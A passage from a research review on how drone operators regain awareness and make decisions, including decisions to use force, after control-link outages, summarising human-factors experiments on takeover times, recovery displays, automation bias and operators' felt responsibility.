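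These times are probably shorter than they would be in practice. The controllers knew before each session how long they would wait for the route and when the drone would turn. Nobody told them whether a link would fail, but one failed in 13 of the 14 sessions, so a failure is unlikely to have surprised them.

The workload ratings that controllers gave throughout the session were not reliably higher while they waited to learn the drone's route. When the route came by voice, they rated the session as safer after a four-minute wait (8.5 out of 10) than after a one-minute wait (6.9), perhaps because they had used the time to clear the surrounding airspace. When asked directly, however, they preferred the short wait. Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers get the route within two minutes and that the drone then fly straight for at least four more minutes.

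How often a link is declared lost depends partly on how long an exchange over it can stay unfinished before that counts as a loss. Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2019) varied this time limit in *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers' Performance*. The shorter limit doubled the number of declared losses, and air traffic controllers performed worse with it and liked it less.

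All this favours drones that wait before declaring the link lost and wait again before turning. The crew of an armed drone may want it to react sooner, because flying straight on over a battlefield may take it towards air defences, and there are no airliners nearby to benefit from the delay.

The controller studies contain almost no data about the crew. In the simulation by Fern and colleagues, a member of the research team played the drone's operator, responding to an on-screen alert with a script so that every controller heard the same words at the same moment. The 228 seconds are indirect evidence of the crew's workload, because someone had to read out the route and stay available while the controller typed and corrected it. In a real outage, that person would also be trying to restore the link. A crew in civil airspace could easily spend several minutes on this conversation and would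 have little attention left for remembering what was happening on the ground.

### People who supervise drones and robots

A few experiments have had ordinary participants act as drone operators, though without breaking the link. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, had three groups operate a drone simulator: pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background. Each worked at one of two levels of automation. The software acts only when the operator approves under "management by consent" (operator in the loop), but acts unless the operator objects under "management by exception" (operator on the loop). Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness.

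This appears to contradict Endsley and Kiris, but the participants were kept busy checking images and never had to take over from failed automation, which is when the earlier experiment showed the harm. The thesis therefore does not show that an operator on the loop is as ready for a lost link as one who has been approving every step.

Watching a drone seems harder than watching a car. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) showed 18 students and research staff camera views from an autonomous car or drone on three large monitors. After about ten seconds an alarm sounded, and up to three other vehicles approached from around 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they felt sure of what had happened, then reported how many vehicles had come, from where and in what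 order.

After each trial, participants rated their own awareness. With the screens alone, the average was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. The drone average rose to 21.5 with a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were. In the component ratings, participants said that the drone demanded more of them than the car (5.8 compared with 3.9) and that they gave it more attention (5.1 compared with 4.5), yet they understood less (4.3 compared with 5.0).

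The comparison isn't quite fair to drones. Other aircraft could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, while vehicles could approach the car from only eight, all on one level. The difference is partly realistic, since aircraft do approach at different heights, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of height from that of having more positions to watch. Participants also had no controls and no time limit, so although the approaching vehicles took only a little over three seconds to arrive, people could finish working out the event after it was over.

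A more serious worry is that the results are all self-ratings. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this rating method followed people's confidence more closely than the accuracy of their knowledge. After an outage, an operator who is confident but wrong is dangerous, yet would score well for awareness on this kind of questionnaire.

Experience affects when people intervene and how much their intervention helps. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot that was exploring tunnels by itself. In each of four recorded runs, the robot got into trouble, for instance by jamming itself in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per run by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers ran the simulation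 forward to see what the intervention would have achieved.

The 11 novices intervened earliest, usually at the first visible sign of trouble. The 11 people with some background in robotics and the five experienced operators gave the robot longer to recover on its own, and it then explored a larger area. After a novice intervened, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area than it did without help. In one of the four runs, the robot did better alone than with human help.

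The novices were not aware of this. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8), while the middle group averaged 4.2.

The exact differences between groups should be treated with caution, because only five of the operators were experienced. The statistics also appear to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person did four of them, which would make the differences look firmer than they are. The overall pattern is still plausible, and it matters for drones because an inexperienced operator may be tempted to take control as soon as the link returns, even when the software is doing well enough.

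However, an expert can wait ten seconds, with very little lost, to see whether the tunnel robot will free itself. An expert whose drone is four seconds from impact has no time to wait, and nobody in this study had to choose between acting at once and not acting at all. An expert's advantage in that situation would have to come from recognising the scene faster, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure.

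### The missing test of an armed mission

None of these experiments cut the link without warning while a crew was carrying out a simulated attack, so the time an operator needs to reorient has to be estimated from studies of other tasks. The choice of task greatly affects the result. If a takeover takes eight seconds rather than the drivers' three, the longest outage that still allows an abort falls from 8.8 seconds to 3.8. No measurements so far show which takeover time is closer for a soldier operating a loitering munition.

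It is just as unclear what kind of mistake to expect from operators. If they mainly act too late, it is safest for the drone to break off unless it hears from them. If they mainly act at once on a wrong belief, it would be better to keep the controls locked briefly after the signal returns. The controller studies don't show which mistake to expect, because controllers type routes and never take over an aircraft.

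Stress could change the results in either direction, because some operators might act faster under pressure and others might freeze. Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, but braking is nearly always a safe first move for them. An operator with a weapon in flight has no comparably safe option, since calling off the attack may let an enemy escape and letting it continue may kill a bystander.

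The studies described here also don't show how well a crew recovers after different lengths of time without a picture, such as five seconds, 30 seconds and ten minutes. The memory experiments stopped at about a minute. The lost-link simulations lasted several minutes, but the people tested could see the drone on radar throughout.

Part of the trouble is that surprise is hard to produce in a laboratory. Fern and colleagues didn't warn their controllers about the emergencies, but each controller then met eight of them in ten sessions. Only the first can catch someone unprepared, so an experiment with 20 crews would yield only 20 unexpected losses of link. Trained operators are also scarce. Jiang and colleagues included every expert they could find, which was only five. Armed forces may have run such trials and kept the results secret.

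Accident reports alone cannot establish how often crews recover, because investigators mostly look at interruptions that ended badly. An estimate would also need to include the times when the link came back and nothing went wrong.

### When software takes over again

Control also passes from the operator back to the software. If an operator regains the link for two seconds, corrects the drone's course and loses the link again, the software has to carry on from a position it did not steer the drone to. This is no problem for most preset lost-link behaviour, because the drone flies to the next point on a stored route, but it can be a problem for software that steers using a memory.

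Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied software of that kind in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. A recurrent neural network, which combines each new set of sensor readings with an internal summary of what came before, controlled their simulated drone. The network learned by trial and error to reach a destination without hitting anything.

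The drone needed the memory because it received little information at any one time. Ten other aircraft moved around a square 20 metres wide, and the drone received tracks for only the nearest three within its sensor range, often a fraction of a second late. Its destination was visible for half a second and then hidden for four seconds. A network without memory reached the destination in only about 10 percent of attempts, even with three other aircraft instead of ten.

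To measure the effect of an interruption, the researchers flew each mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with the network in control throughout and once with something else taking over for one or two seconds before returning control. They excluded pairs of flights with a collision during the interruption or in the first 1.5 seconds afterwards, so that the network wasn't held responsible for hazards that already existed when it regained control.

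In 15 percent of the remaining pairs, the interrupted flight later ended in a collision that the undisturbed one avoided. In 23 percent, it failed to complete a mission that the undisturbed one completed. One type of interruption represented a lost control link. The drone flew straight ahead until the network's commands got through again, as it might if the network ran in a ground station. When this interruption lasted one second, about a fifth of the flights failed where the undisturbed flight succeeded. When it lasted two seconds, 23 percent did.

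An interruption can cause harm by moving the drone to a different position and by altering the network's memory, which keeps updating while other commands steer the drone. To isolate the second effect, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position. The collision rate rose by 4.6 percent, so the altered memory was harmful by itself, though it was not the only cause of harm.

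They also checked what the memory contained. Before an interruption, a simple statistical test could recover information from it such as the drone's position and the distance to the nearest aircraft a second earlier. Afterwards the test recovered less, particularly about the past. New sensor readings soon restore information about the present, but the history stays lost. The disturbance then tends to sustain itself, because a slightly wrong memory produces slightly wrong commands, which take the drone to places it would not otherwise have gone.

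This looks like the human problem of resuming a task, in that one long break is worse than several short ones. In a separate test, the interrupted flight failed while its uninterrupted twin succeeded in 48 percent of pairs after a single two-second interruption, but in only about 30 percent after four half-second interruptions. Unlike a person cut off by a lost downlink, who receives nothing, the network kept receiving sensor data throughout. Wiping its memory when control returned, so that it could start afresh, made the results worse.

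The network performed better when it also received the command it had last proposed and information on whether something else had been steering. In three redesigned versions, collisions after an interruption fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and lost missions fell from 23 percent to between 7 and 14 percent. In uninterrupted flight, the redesigned versions did at least about as well as the original.

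Conrad and colleagues also let a human operator interrupt the flights, to avoid a collision or to point the drone towards its destination. In about 65 percent of all pairs of flights with the original network, the undisturbed flight succeeded but the interrupted one failed. With the redesigned versions, this happened in 21 to 25 percent of pairs. Only one person took part, with 40 interrupted flights for each version, so these results may reflect that person's flying as much as the software.

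The simulation was also very different from combat. The drone moved in two dimensions at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and carried no weapon. Terminal guidance that keeps following an object after it passes behind a tree must store some record of what the object looked like or where it was going. A brief correction by the operator might disturb it in a similar way, but Conrad and colleagues did not test this.

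Even corrections meant to help could make a flight fail. In one test, an automatic supervisor with perfect knowledge of the traffic could take control when another aircraft came within two metres, and gave it back once every aircraft was at least three metres away. With the original network, in roughly 47 percent of all pairs, the interrupted flight failed while the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded. An operator who briefly regains the link may therefore do better to leave the course alone than to make a small improvement and lose the signal again, at least if the drone navigates from memory and cannot detect that someone else was flying.

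## Tests of displays, procedures and training that help operators return

To decide whether to leave the drone alone, an operator who has just regained the link needs to know who is flying it and what it is about to do. Researchers have tested several displays that might help, with mixed results. In most of these experiments, they called participants away from a working screen while the computer kept recording. An operator who loses the downlink has no such recording, so the results apply only partly to a lost link.

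### Before the link fails

A warning that the signal is weakening gives the operator a moment to prepare. Work by Trafton and colleagues suggests that even a second or two would help, at least for people new to the task. Chen and colleagues describe a drone-control experiment in which people responded faster, and with fewer false alarms, to warnings they could sense directly than to those they had to work out from symbols. By that reasoning, a border that thickens around the picture should work better than a signal-strength figure in a corner. Operators at the front may not hear an audible warning, and Chen and colleagues suggest vibration for noisy places.

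The operator can use the warning to check which preset behaviour is loaded. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, treat such behaviours as permissions that a person can change in flight. In one example, which came out of discussions with the US Navy, a drone with a low battery normally flies home. If it has found someone overboard and no other help is near, the software cancels the return, so the drone comes down in the water and marks the spot. A person can reverse that decision. This is a design proposal without a user test, but it shows why operators need to memorise more than "it flies home". A crew could rehearse by stating, at each stage of the flight, what the drone would do if the link failed at that moment. Pilots in the FleetScape study by Xu and colleagues asked for more planning before take-off, and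 one said that knowing where each drone was going would show where to direct attention.

Only the first emergency could be a real surprise in the simulation by Fern and colleagues, and training with unannounced dropouts has to overcome the same problem. Instructors could scatter a few dropouts through many ordinary sessions and vary their length. Some should be partial failures, like the one that misled the Predator crew in 2016, and in some the right response should be to leave the software in control.

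Practice alone may not be enough. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) found in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* that people used an unhelpful replay tool as often in their third session as in their first. Trainees probably need to see afterwards what they missed.

### While the link is down

Operators can mistake a frozen picture for a live one, so the console should change its appearance as soon as data stops, for instance by removing the colour from the picture and printing the time since last contact across it. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Foundation models on the bridge*. They had five people take over a small vessel from a control room on shore after its software had reacted to a flag warning of divers. The participants wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking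 it. The interface showed the time since detection on a map, where people watching the camera picture easily missed it. The study used one scenario and five people from the researchers' own circle, so it can suggest design ideas but does not show whether they work.

The console can also draw where the drone might be. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 200 metres in eight seconds. If it has followed its programmed route, it is close to a known point on that route, but an operator who can't confirm this has to consider a circle of about 12.6 hectares around its last known position. A good display would show the expected path and the outer limit, and perhaps a slower-growing ring around each person in the last good frame.

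Some experimental evidence supports drawing the drone's expected path. Chen and colleagues report that in a simulated industrial process, dotted lines showing what the automation intended to do helped operators predict its behaviour, even in unfamiliar situations. However, a sharp drone symbol could mislead operators about how precisely the drone's position is known. When simulated drones lost satellite navigation in the FleetScape study, their displayed positions became unreliable, and pilots used those positions only as a rough guide while steering by the camera. An operator without a downlink has no camera view, so the symbol has to show that the drone's position is uncertain.

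The last good video frame should stay visible while the operator tries to restore the link. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues review, shrinking the window of an interrupting task by about 75 percent, so that it hid less of the main task, helped people resume faster and look back to the right place. The benefit is likely to be smaller if the drone has kept moving during the interruption.

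### Replays and timelines

In a test by St. John and colleagues, people took longer to report changes they had missed when they could replay the missed period at high speed than when they had no aid. The 35 participants monitored about 50 aircraft on a naval display and reported significant changes, such as a turn towards their own ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for 30 seconds or two minutes. Without an aid, participants took 23 seconds on average to report a change that had happened during a blank. With a replay at 20 times normal speed, they took 32 seconds and reported only half of the changes. They still used the replay more than 30 times per session.

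A written table of changes worked far better. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and people took about 10 seconds to report each change and missed none. People also missed few changes when another version put a red marker on each changed aircraft without describing the change, but they made the most errors with this version because they guessed what had happened.

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought a better replay might succeed, since the earlier one had forced people to watch all of it. Their version had a timeline that let users jump to any event. One variant also let users play a chosen stretch at about ten times normal speed. Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time.

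The aids had no significant effect on recovery time. People with an aid noticed 90 percent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 percent for those without, but with only nine participants the difference is just a trend. The aids seemed to speed up complex decisions and slow down simple ones. Students without an aid glanced at the map and acted at once if the change was obvious, while those with one went through the timeline first.

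Scott and colleagues call the improvement in accuracy on simple decisions significant, although its p-value of 0.102 just misses their lenient threshold of 0.1. Chen and colleagues later described both variants as effective, which overstates the evidence. The design advice is more useful than the statistics: the user should control the replay, and the display should summarise events visually, include only those that bear on the mission, and show how they relate to the present situation. Several students had found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the entries about threats and targets, and used those about the drones' status only to fill in the researchers' report form.

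*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up, describes a clearer case of an aid that did not help. Twelve people played the commander of a drone team protecting a convoy, and left for a minute at a time. Half of them had a timeline of attacks, lost drones, late strikes and changes in link status. The timeline did not significantly improve speed or accuracy. Among the six participants in military officer training, those with the timeline took 25 seconds longer on average to recover. That figure is hard to reconcile with the spread of recovery times reported for the same six people, so it may apply only to the harder decisions.

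Only two people clicked on the timeline, which was on a tablet away from the large wall screens. Six of the twelve said they used the simpler method of noting the time when they left and looking for newer messages when they returned. A drone crew could do the same without extra equipment.

The timeline may have needed a better design. In a later study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), which also used a simulated drone team, an aid made recovery faster and more accurate, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

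The results were more worrying in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), in which 62 students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon hostile ones would arrive and firing missiles at them. One group had a table of changes modelled on the successful one, another had a display of when each aircraft would come closest, and a third had no aid. Both aids had improved situation awareness in earlier work with the same simulation. After interruptions, however, both groups with an aid resumed more slowly than the group without one, their decisions stayed slow for longer, and they defended the ship less well. Eye tracking suggested that people without an aid took in more of the display.

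The difference in tasks most likely explains the conflict with St. John and colleagues' results. Their participants only had to find changes, which the table listed. The students defending the ship had several other things to do, and the table was one more thing to look at. A drone operator at reconnection is in much the same position as the students, with an aircraft to manage and perhaps a weapon to stop.

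All these aids also require a computer to keep monitoring the situation while the operator is away. After a lost downlink, the operator can watch a replay only if the drone recorded its own video and can send it over a link that has barely recovered. Even then, the replay shows only what the camera was pointing at.

### Drones that explain themselves

A drone can at least explain its own actions. Agrawal and colleagues say the explanation should include the information the drone had at the time, what it decided and why. A person who disagrees with the reasoning can then watch the drone more closely or restrict what it may do.

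Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested explanations on 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. Participants watched recordings of about 90 seconds showing a simulated search by several drones. When two drones reacted to something at once, 64 percent of the online workers understood both events from brief explanations, and 48 percent from detailed ones. Each worker saw only one of five videos, so the gap probably amounts to two or three people. The most common complaint was that things were happening too fast, which also suggests that brief explanations work better. On average, participants could report about four details correctly, and the researchers suggest limiting an explanation to four items.

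Some of the explanations were wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed a person was there. The online workers answered 23 percent of questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

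Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made the bias worse. The experiment can't establish that, because no group watched the drones without explanations, and spotting a false person may be harder than recognising mist. It does show that an explanation offers little protection when the drone has misread the scene. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80 percent of the online workers checked its video or said they wanted to. When two did, only about 20 percent looked at both videos. A few looked at the still images in the explanation box instead of the live video.

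### Taking control back

One message in that study worked well. When a drone's command to return home failed, a controller symbol blinked beside a request for manual control, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would take over. In the study by Christensen and colleagues, vessel operators could override the software immediately with a joystick, yet several were unsure whether the software was steering or only making suggestions. The operators also found the software's written reasoning too long to read when they needed to act.

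FleetScape shows each drone's mode the same way on a three-dimensional model of the site, a flat map and a status list. Six experienced pilots used it in a headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, and could take manual control of any one. An early prototype zoomed in on the selected drone, turned the view to match and followed it. This made taking over quicker, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom and a marker above the drone.

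The pilots' awareness of drone status, measured by pausing the simulation to ask them questions, fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. With larger fleets, they tended to leave the drones alone until something went wrong. The study didn't compare the display with another interface, so it can't show that the display helped. The drones also lost only satellite navigation, never their control link.

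An explicit acceptance step would keep the operator's controls inactive after reconnection until the operator confirms the takeover. Ideally, the console would also check that its settings match what the drone is doing. Such a step could have stopped the old rudder command in the April 2015 crash and the idle throttle in 2016. But it takes time, which an operator trying to stop an attack may not have, so the console should require acceptance for steering but not for an abort.

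### What a summary costs

Every aid described here takes time to read, and in several tests that time outweighed the benefit. A shorter message, such as "target area clear", takes a second to read, but it leaves out the evidence, and a hurried operator may accept it instead of looking. In a fault-diagnosis experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated system.

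The summary could sensibly cover what the operator cannot see, such as the drone's mode and the route it took, while the operator judges the scene from the live picture. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend that the software direct the operator to the video when its detections are uncertain. They expect this to work better than showing a confidence score, but have not tested it.

### A screen for the eight-second outage

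In the earlier example, the picture returns four seconds before impact, but the operator needs 5.2 seconds to abort, so the response has to be at least 1.2 seconds faster. A tone or vibration when live video returns might cut the time to notice it from 1 second to 0.4. Outlining the locked object, so that the operator needn't search for it, might cut reorientation from 2 seconds to 1.4. Together, these assumed savings total exactly 1.2 seconds, which leaves no margin. Reading a five-word message at an ordinary speed of about four words a second would use them up.

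| Item | 8-second outage, 4 seconds left | 10-minute outage, hours of fuel left |
|---|---|---|
| Live picture | At once, with the locked object outlined | At once, beside the last good frame |
| Who is steering | One word on the picture | One word on the picture |
| Abort | Available at once | Available at once if a weapon is in flight |
| Acceptance of steering | Wait | Before the first steering command |
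| What the drone did and why | Wait | Next, in four items at most |
| Timeline or table of changes | Wait | After that, linked to the map |
| Cause of the outage | Wait | Last, unless the link is failing again |

Even the outline around the target could distract the operator. Chen and colleagues note that people can focus on graphics laid over video and overlook something else in the picture, although a later experiment found a weaker effect. A bright box could draw the operator's eye away from someone walking in from the edge of the frame, so the outline should be thin and the rest of the picture clear.

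If the outage lasts nine seconds instead of eight, only three seconds remain, which is too short for a considered decision even with this screen. Any protection for a passer-by then has to come from the preset behaviour and from when the operator chose to lock on, both of which are decided before the link fails.

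## Experiments on decisions to use force after a handover

An operator can act before impact and still make the wrong decision, because they missed part of what happened and have to rely on the software's account of it. There are two opposing views on how useful the operator's decision is. On the safeguard view, even a brief look at the live picture may let the operator notice a bystander whom the software missed. On the scapegoat view, the operator mostly approves an attack already under way and takes the blame if it goes wrong.

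*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) makes the scapegoat argument with the example of a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands over to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. A driver with too little time and situation awareness to intervene was never in control, but is held responsible for a fault in the design. Researchers call this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

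### Seven seconds to choose

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report an online experiment with a late handover. They recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the data of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. After 30 seconds, a tone announced a critical situation, such as strong wind, a failed camera or trees ahead. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They therefore decided from memory, like an operator whose downlink has failed, although they had watched the drone continuously until then.

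A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In each of the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and it was always available, so participants with one option could hardly choose the wrong action. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

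People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one option also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. By a standard conversion of the published test statistics, the number of options accounted for roughly 36 percent of the variation in felt responsibility (a large effect for a psychology experiment), 21 percent for causality and 6 percent for knowledge.

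Participants did not clearly assign the missing responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were about the same in all groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI system's responsibility. It reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options, but its summary reports none.

Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth video, but people with two or more options still felt responsible for losing it. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which only appear to give the operator a choice. An abort button that lights up a second too late to work would be one. An operator who pressed it might feel guilty for years about a death they could not have prevented.

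*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports how well the same participants performed. Those with one option chose more accurately and faster than the rest, which was inevitable because the system was always right. Removing bad options did not give people a good understanding of the situation. According to the fitted model, people with two options got only about half of their first decisions right, no better than chance, and improved to between 60 and 70 percent in later rounds.

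Even participants with a single action to approve took about four seconds to make the first decision and about three to make later ones. The time budget for the locked drone allowed a total of two seconds for deciding and acting, which now seems too short.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous did better, by about five percentage points for each point on the seven-point scale. But participants learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

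### Worthless advice about whether to fire

The system in that experiment gave good advice until the last video. Faas and colleagues expect that overseers would also tend to follow bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that support this expectation, one with 135 students at a Californian university and the other with 423 American adults recruited online.

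Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and a robot told them that it could make mistakes. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants judged the photograph again, and finally chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

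| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against first identification when deciding whether to fire, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

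It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a box with cameras. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, so accuracy over the whole task fell by 9 and 12 percentage points, about half the losses shown in the table.

Changing one's mind was partly reasonable. When two equally accurate observers disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9), and anyone who believes that should usually defer to the robot. This belief was wrong, but they received no feedback that could have corrected it. Drone operators also seldom get such feedback in time.

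The rounds in which the robot agreed are closer to what happens after a lost link. An operator who locked the drone onto a target has already judged the target hostile, and a "still tracking" message from the software seems to confirm that judgement. In the experiments, agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100, and they almost never reconsidered, although roughly three in ten of their first judgements were wrong. Holbrook and colleagues had no group without a robot, so people who hear nothing may be just as unlikely to reconsider, but a message that seems to confirm the target gives an operator no reason to look again.

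One result supports the safeguard view. Participants were less willing to give up a judgement that the people below were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice more strongly when it is to harm others than when it is to hold back. This tendency would help an operator who had seen civilians before the link failed, but not one who had seen only the target.

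### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested advice on a much larger sample, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. They justify studying the problem by citing two accidents in 2003, in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems contributed to three deaths.

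Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

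People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The figures for Holbrook and colleagues' two groups are about 30 and 35 percent when counted the same way, including both advice that agreed with a person's first answer and advice that disagreed, so the results are closer than they first appear. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by 1.7 points.

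The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence. If they are right, a short introduction to how terminal guidance works could make a new operator trust it more than no introduction at all. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong.

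A person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well, so switching is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Most participants also had good reason to want help. During practice, with clear pictures and no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing. People switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, so the effect was not limited to machines. However, they switched more often for an untested algorithm than for an untested human.

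### Cadets and officers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the junior personnel who would do such a task. Several smaller studies used military participants. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. The participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack. Four seconds is also the time that remains in the example of the eight-second outage.

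The participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it clearly was not, and 60 percent of those where it would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure. The paper reports no effect of AI advice or time pressure on these rates. This is weak evidence for the safeguard view. If the advice sometimes favoured attacking and sometimes holding back, its effects could cancel out in the average, and the researchers did not report how often participants followed it.

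On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets' felt responsibility fell only slightly, from 75 to 69 with AI advice and from 73 to 71 when they had four seconds instead of 15. Faas and colleagues found a much larger drop among people who had only one option. The two results are consistent because the cadets still had a real choice.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), another experiment from the same group, used an AI adviser that consistently leaned towards either attack or restraint. The adviser did influence cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets again said they felt less responsible when they had an AI adviser, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases. A low responsibility rating on a questionnaire may therefore not capture everything an operator feels about a strike.

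People still seem to be swayed by an adviser they know well. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 American military cadets a robot or a human adviser for three months of command exercises. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant killing more civilians, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the others protected civilians more than they had at first.

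Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because they had second thoughts. The reversal is still encouraging, because it suggests that one piece of advice does not permanently change what people value. But it took a second message and time to reconsider, which an operator with four seconds left does not get.

### When the operator is a safeguard

The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* provides the clearest evidence against automation bias. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that interpreted the scene. The software made no significant difference to their decisions in simple situations, where they trusted what they saw themselves.

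An outage removes those conditions. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people who deferred to the robot were less confident at first (about 50 out of 100) than those who kept to their own judgment (about 66). Time pressure also makes errors harder to catch. In a study by Tatasciore and Loft, cited by Salatino and colleagues, people who assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice caught fewer of its mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

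The safeguard view is plausible for a Reaper crew that gets its video back with hours of fuel left, if the crew uses that time to check the scene itself. The scapegoat view fits the evidence better for someone who has four seconds to decide and a message that the drone is still on target. The claim about blame is less well supported, because these experiments measured how responsible people felt, not how others judged them or whether they were legally responsible.

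Operators who feel less responsible may still suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with drone swarms, disputes the idea that distance and reduced control protect operators from it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) suggests that operators under this kind of strain may cope by trusting automatic functions too much, or by deliberately working around them to regain control. Too much trust would make an operator less likely to question a target lock after an outage, while working around the automation could lead them to take control too early.

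### Starting an attack and stopping one

None of these experiments interrupted a control link, and no lives were at stake. Most participants were students, cadets or people paid a few pounds or dollars to take part online. Results from delivery drones may not carry over to armed ones, because the setting affects moral choices. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) put Air Force cadets and civilian students through simulated drone missions in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants became less willing to do so as the social "value" of that person rose, especially in military missions.

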